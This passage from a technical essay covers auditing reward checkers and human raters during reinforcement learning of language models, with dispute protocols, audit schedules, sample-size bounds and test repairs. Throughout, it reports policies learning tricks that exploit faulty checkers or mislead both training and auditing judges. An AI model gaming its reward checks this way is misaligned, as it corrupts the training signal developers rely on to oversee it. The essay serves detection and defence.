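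Sun and colleagues then tested 27 models as judges on the finished set. Strong judges tended to fail on the same hard recordings, and a vote among three of them beat the best single judge by only about a point. But on 99% of the recordings, at least one judge was right. If people reviewed every recording on which the judges disagreed, they would therefore see nearly all the errors, though probably many correct verdicts too.

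### A protocol for disputed cases

These studies support a procedure like the following for each case that the developer sends to people:

1. A rater judges the output without seeing the checker's verdict, confidence or reasoning, and writes down a verdict and a reason.
2. The rater then sees the checker's evidence, such as quoted passages or the input and result of a test, without its reasoning or conclusion.
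3. The rater gives a second verdict and records what evidence, if any, changed it. The developer keeps both verdicts.
4. If the rater and the checker still disagree, an expert reads the reasons on both sides, decides the case and records whether the cause was a checker error, a rater error or an unclear standard.
5. If a test, answer key or guideline caused the dispute, whoever maintains it makes the repair and reruns the checker on earlier outputs for the same task.

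The first two steps have to stay separate because some evidence reveals the checker's verdict. A programmer who sees that a function returned 3 where the test expected 4 knows that the test failed. It is then useful to ask whether the task really requires 4. Some cases where the rater and the checker agree should also go through the second step, so that a request to look again doesn't reveal a dispute.

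The blind verdict is the right one for estimating the rater's error rates and how often the rater and checker make the same mistakes. The revised verdict, or the expert's decision, is a better basis for the reward.

An expert settles disputes because neither the rater nor the checker is reliable enough to win by default. On the low-confidence sentences in the DeepMind study, an unaided rater would have contradicted the checker about 42% of the time and been right in about 58% of those disputes. Always siding with the rater would improve on the checker's labels, but many of the changed labels would be wrong. Ideally, the expert wouldn't know which reason came from the rater.

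Fixing the guideline can save more work than settling individual cases. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo relabeled sentences by what they imply about the speaker, such as that they are vegetarian. Annotators judged the sentences before seeing any model output, and a senior expert settled some of their disagreements with the model. When the same ambiguity kept coming up, the team added a rule to the guideline, such as one covering past-tense statements like "I was vegetarian 10 years ago".

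Changing a guideline can make old labels unusable. After the guideline revision, agreement (kappa) between the old and new labels for a speaker's gender was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. A developer who changes a guideline therefore needs to recheck old labels before comparing them with new ones or training on both.

When the expert couldn't decide, Duolingo's rule was to keep the annotator's original label unless there was clear evidence against it. That makes sense for a dataset in which every item needs a label. In reinforcement learning, it seems safer to exclude the output from the update and send the task for repair.

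No published study appears to have tested this whole sequence or trained a policy on its verdicts. Each step has some support, but the studies measured label quality, and their raters judged sentences, conversations and recordings of agents, so they don't show how well the procedure would work for maintainers reviewing code.

The procedure also misses confident errors that raters and checkers share. If the checker is confident, confidence routing never sends the case to a person. If the case reaches a rater for another reason and the rater makes the same mistake, there is no dispute for the expert to settle. A second model may not help much, since model judges often share confident errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which passing on only the cases one judge was uncertain about saved money but barely beat the best single judge. To find shared errors, the developer has to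 get reference judgments on a random sample of confident and undisputed verdicts, since judging only the conflicts makes both raters and checkers look better than they are.

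## Auditing both sources during training

Training changes the policy's outputs, so error rates measured for the checker and the raters before training go out of date. Both may judge the untrained policy's outputs well but misjudge its outputs a few hundred steps later.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B correctly rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its J would be only 0.68 on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's. Weaker models tended to make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger ones might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looked sound.

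That study compared separate models and trained none of them, so it does not show how much a checker's error rates change during a training run. A checker that has an answer key may also drift less, because it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Gupta and Joshi treat drift in such checkers as a hypothesis, but they cite a clear case of drift in a run that used the policy's own majority answer as the key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. Human raters can drift too. Those in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted far more wrong outputs after the model was trained than before.

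The proof by Moya and colleagues implies that no one can tell from the training log which accepted outputs are wrong, so someone has to judge the outputs. It is better to start early, because in their model wrong outputs push training more strongly towards further wrong outputs as their share of the accepted outputs grows.

### A schedule for audits

A reasonable schedule repeats these steps at fixed intervals:

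1. Save a checkpoint of the policy and draw fresh outputs from it, both on training prompts and on prompts that training never uses.
2. Have the checker and a blind rater judge each output, and sort the outputs into the four combinations of verdicts.
3. Take a random sample from each combination, with extra outputs from the group that both accept, especially those with the highest reward.
4. Give the samples to reference judges who see neither verdict and don't know which group an output came from.
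5. Scale the results up to the full batch, and record them next to the average training reward.

Sampling only outputs on which the sources disagree would repeat the mistake of discrepant analysis. Outputs that both sources accept need extra attention because neither source flags their errors. Among these, high-reward outputs matter most because training makes them more common.

The high-reward outputs need scaling separately, just as the four groups do. Suppose both sources accept 489 outputs, and the developer audits 50 of the 100 with the highest reward and 50 of the other 389. If 10 of the first sample and 2 of the second are wrong, the developer can estimate that 20 of the 100 and about 16 of the 389 are wrong, which is 36 outputs, or about 7% of the group.

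How often to audit depends on how fast the policy can change. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker was accepting nearly every output by about step 50, so auditing every 100 steps would have been too late. It seems sensible to audit often at first and less often once several audits have found little change. Egashira and colleagues could measure error rates at every step on the 256 outputs they were already generating, because a program could compute the true answers. Developers can do the same on any part of the training set for which they have trusted answers.

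If a source gives scores instead of passes and failures, the audit can measure how often it ranks outputs wrongly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines selection error as the chance that a source scores the worse of two outputs higher, with ties counting as half. One checker in that study tested only whether an explanation contained the right decision, and its selection error was 0.504, no better than guessing. Another had a selection error of 0.208 because it didn't detect padding. The study also records whether a checker's scores are too high or too low on average, and compares the training reward with an exact reward during the run.

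### How many outputs to audit

If a share *p* of a group is wrong, the chance that *n* random audits all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean audit leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 audits find no false positives, the false positive rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Zhu and Kang used the same reasoning when they checked 100 verdicts from a language model judge, found no mistakes, and put its error rate at no more than 3%.

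The bound applies only to the group the sample came from. Suppose both sources accept 9,000 of 10,000 outputs, and 300 audits of that group find nothing wrong. Up to 90 of the 9,000 could still be wrong. If 90 are wrong, and the other 1,000 outputs are all wrong too, both sources would have accepted 90 of the 1,090 wrong outputs, a joint false positive rate of about 8%.

A clean overall audit also shows little about any single task. Zhang measured how often weak tests accepted wrong programs, and on one task only four sampled programs passed the tests. None of the four was wrong, but the true false-positive rate for that task could still have been as high as 60%.

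Even a large audit may miss a rare error that the policy can exploit. If one accepted output in 1,000 uses some trick, an audit of 300 accepted outputs has a 74% chance of missing it. Spreading those 300 checks over the run is more likely to catch the trick if it becomes more common during training. In this made-up example, the odds that an accepted output uses the trick double every 50 steps, and the developer audits 60 accepted outputs every 100 steps.

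| Step | Accepted outputs that use the trick | Chance that 60 audits include one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 200 | 1.6% | 61% |
| 300 | 6% | 98% |
| 400 | 20% | Over 99.9% |

By step 300, after 240 audits, the developer has almost certainly seen the trick. But reference judges still have to recognize it as an error, and if the trick spreads much faster than this, the policy may learn it thoroughly between two audits.

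### Judging each source by its own job

An audit can make a good checker look bad because the policy has improved. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied tasks with two requirements, such as getting the right answer and putting it in a box. They measured a learned format checker's AUC, the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure. Training raised the policy's success rate on school maths problems from 30% to 65%, but the checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing.

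The checker could still recognize a missing box. The policy had simply stopped forgetting the box, so nearly all the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format, which a format checker can't detect. If *q* is the share of failures that have the right format, even a perfect format checker has

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

In this experiment *q* rose from 0.16 to 0.96, so a perfect checker would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52.

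The same thing can happen when developers audit tests against a maintainer's judgment. In the earlier example of 100 patches, 60 worked and 30 were fit to merge, and tests that identified working patches perfectly had a J of 0.57 for mergeability. If training brings the policy to 95 working patches and 50 mergeable ones, the tests accept 45 of the 50 unmergeable patches, and their J falls to 0.1 even though they still identify working patches perfectly. The fall shows that the specification gap now accounts for most of the failures, so rewriting the tests of behaviour would waste effort.

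Retraining a checker in response to such an audit can damage it. The policy's recent outputs contain few examples of the failures the checker is supposed to catch, so it may get worse at recognizing them. In an experiment on electrocardiograms, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a checker on whether the whole task had succeeded. It became worse at catching failures in other outputs, and constraint violations increased. Keeping enough of the relevant failures in the retraining data prevented the damage. A developer should therefore keep a store of old failures and use it to both audit and retrain the checker. A reward model that stands in for raters probably needs the same precaution.

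### Using a trusted judge for some of the rewards

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasionally using a perfect checker could prevent these failures in a run with a faulty one. When the perfect checker supplied the rewards every 10 steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were mostly just delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every 2 steps.

In most cases the policy still learned the habit that triggered the faulty checker, and that checker's false positive rate still rose to 1. The policy's outputs came to combine the habit with correct reasoning. Once every output passed the faulty checker, the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect checker. Because the habit remained, the result is less reassuring for a developer who objects to the habit itself.

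The method would also take a lot of time if the trusted judge were a person. These runs had up to 500 steps with 256 outputs each, so a 500-step run would need 12,800 judgments if the judge were used every 10 steps, and 64,000 if it were used every 2. Sun and colleagues needed 47 minutes for each agent recording in their reference set. At that rate, 12,800 judgments would take about 10,000 hours.

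Moya and colleagues propose a method that makes better use of fewer judgments. They audit some of the accepted outputs and use the results to adjust the training updates, pushing the policy away from audited errors and towards correct outputs. In their language model experiment, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed this. The method assumes that the auditors are right, and the adjustment must be strong enough to outweigh the checker's rewards.

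Deliberately chosen audits may be better to train on than random ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of policies without an answer key in which getting labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. For measurement, though, the sample has to be random within each group. Outputs whose audit results have been used in training no longer provide an independent test, so a developer who trains on audits needs a separate set for measurement.

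### Repairing tests and answer keys

If audits keep finding errors on the same tasks, fixing those tasks may take less effort than correcting the rewards. Zhang looked for weak tests before training by having the untrained model write 16 programs for each of 250 simple Python tasks. The original tests, about three per task, accepted some programs that a much larger set of extra tests rejected. The audit predicted well where training would later reward such programs (rank correlation 0.80). Such programs made up 45.9% of rewarded outputs on the tasks the audit had flagged and 2.1% on the others.

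The 18 worst test suites accounted for about half of these outputs, so a developer could start there. The training outputs are worth checking too, since they exposed 74 weak suites that had passed the first audit. But when Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded outputs that had failed the extra tests, only 48% were wrong. The rest included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected, so those tests needed repairs as well.

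Replacing the original tests with the extra ones stopped the training reward from being inflated, but improved accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points, and plausibly by no more than 0.75. The models were small, worked on short tasks, and hadn't learned to exploit the tests. In this case, better tests mostly made the reward more accurate, which is useful for auditing even if it barely improves the policy.

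Correcting answer keys has produced much larger gains. In Zhu and Kang's experiment with database questions, models trained on the corrected answers scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher. One team member proposed each correction and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the check passed. A third person settled the only two disagreements. A correction to the training algorithm didn't reliably help models trained on the original answers, and they still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones.

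The two studies are hard to compare, but the difference in gains makes sense. Zhang's weak tests still rewarded correct programs. In contrast, 62% of the database answers were wrong, and a wrong answer can penalize correct work every time the question comes up.

Repairs can introduce new errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which tests written by a language model to repair weak suites were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference patch. An automated procedure that ran the code before accepting a repair did better, fixing 9 of 11 weak tasks for $3.60. They also describe a project whose changes to graders for tool-using agents cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. After any repair, the developer should rerun the checker on known-good solutions.

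### When the auditor is another model

A stronger language model can judge many more outputs than people can, and it sometimes detects when the policy is misleading the training judge. In some runs by Liu and colleagues, the training judge's reward kept rising while a stronger judge's scores fell, which is the warning an audit should give. In other runs, the policy learned outputs that misled both judges, so both scores rose.

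A bigger model may also add little when the policy is strong. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage as a judge over a 7-billion-parameter model shrank as the models writing the solutions improved, because both judges missed more of the errors.

Gupta and Joshi cite a more encouraging result: an auditing agent independent of the training judge flagged all six runs where the policy had learned to exploit that judge. Six runs is a small sample, and a useful auditor must also avoid flagging healthy runs. A model auditor therefore seems best suited to screening large numbers of outputs, with people judging a random sample of those it clears. If people find errors in that sample, a high score from the auditor does not justify continuing training.

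### When to pause, roll back or write a rule

The clearest reason to pause training is that the reward keeps rising while audited quality stays flat. A constant gap between reward and audited quality is less worrying. In Zhang's runs, the weak tests inflated the reward throughout, but false positives did not become more common and the policy still improved on new problems.

Small audits can't show that quality is flat. With 200 random audits at each of two checkpoints and about 60% of outputs correct, the difference between the checkpoints has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. A thousand audits at each would reduce it to about 4 points, and using the same prompts at both should also help. Frequent audits will produce some false alarms, so it makes sense to use the pause to judge a second sample, drawn mostly from recent high-reward outputs that both sources accept, and to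 look for features that the errors share.

The developer should roll back training if audited quality has clearly fallen, or if one trick appears in many of the rewarded outputs. The first step is to fix whatever rewarded the trick, because the policy may otherwise learn it again. The developer should then return to the last checkpoint from before the trick spread. Fixing the checker and continuing from the current checkpoint is riskier, because a habit that no longer earns extra reward can still appear alongside correct work, as it did in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

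When conflicts keep arising from the same cause, the developer should fix it or write a new rule, even if overall quality is still rising. If 8 of 20 reviewed conflicts come from the same harmless difference in format, the developer should change the checker. If raters keep missing the same kind of bug, they need better instructions or more time. If experts keep disagreeing about whether an answer should include its sources, someone has to decide and add the decision to the task and the guidelines. This review should continue even when the number of conflicts falls, because the number can fall when raters and checkers make the same errors.

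No one seems to have published a test of such stopping rules. Developers should still write down their thresholds before the run starts, because it is tempting to explain away a disappointing audit when the reward and early user reactions look good.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their checkers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. They recommend reporting the following:

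| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Its name, version and settings, including how it extracts answers and which outputs it can handle; what it judges at one time and any length limit; separately, the grader for the final evaluation |
| Checker errors | False positive and false negative rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; attempts to fool any model that acts as a checker; the share of invalid responses |
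| Training | A trusted reward next to the training reward; results for both the final and the best checkpoint; success in one attempt and in several; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one family of models; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model and a test for memorization; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | How often the rewards are right, as well as how often the substitute answers are right |
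| Data | Audited reference answers; examples from other models filtered by true reward; the checker's verdicts and the code |

The fifth item matters because the two figures can be very different. In one study they cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong outputs rarely matched a wrong majority answer.

They also advise against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign that training is healthy.

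The list covers automated checkers. For training that also uses human judgment, a report should add the raters' error rates from blind ratings, their instructions and time limits, and which parts of the checker's output they saw. It should also give the number of reference judgments in each of the four groups. Results from audits during the run would be useful too, because measurements at the start and end can't show when the errors began to spread.
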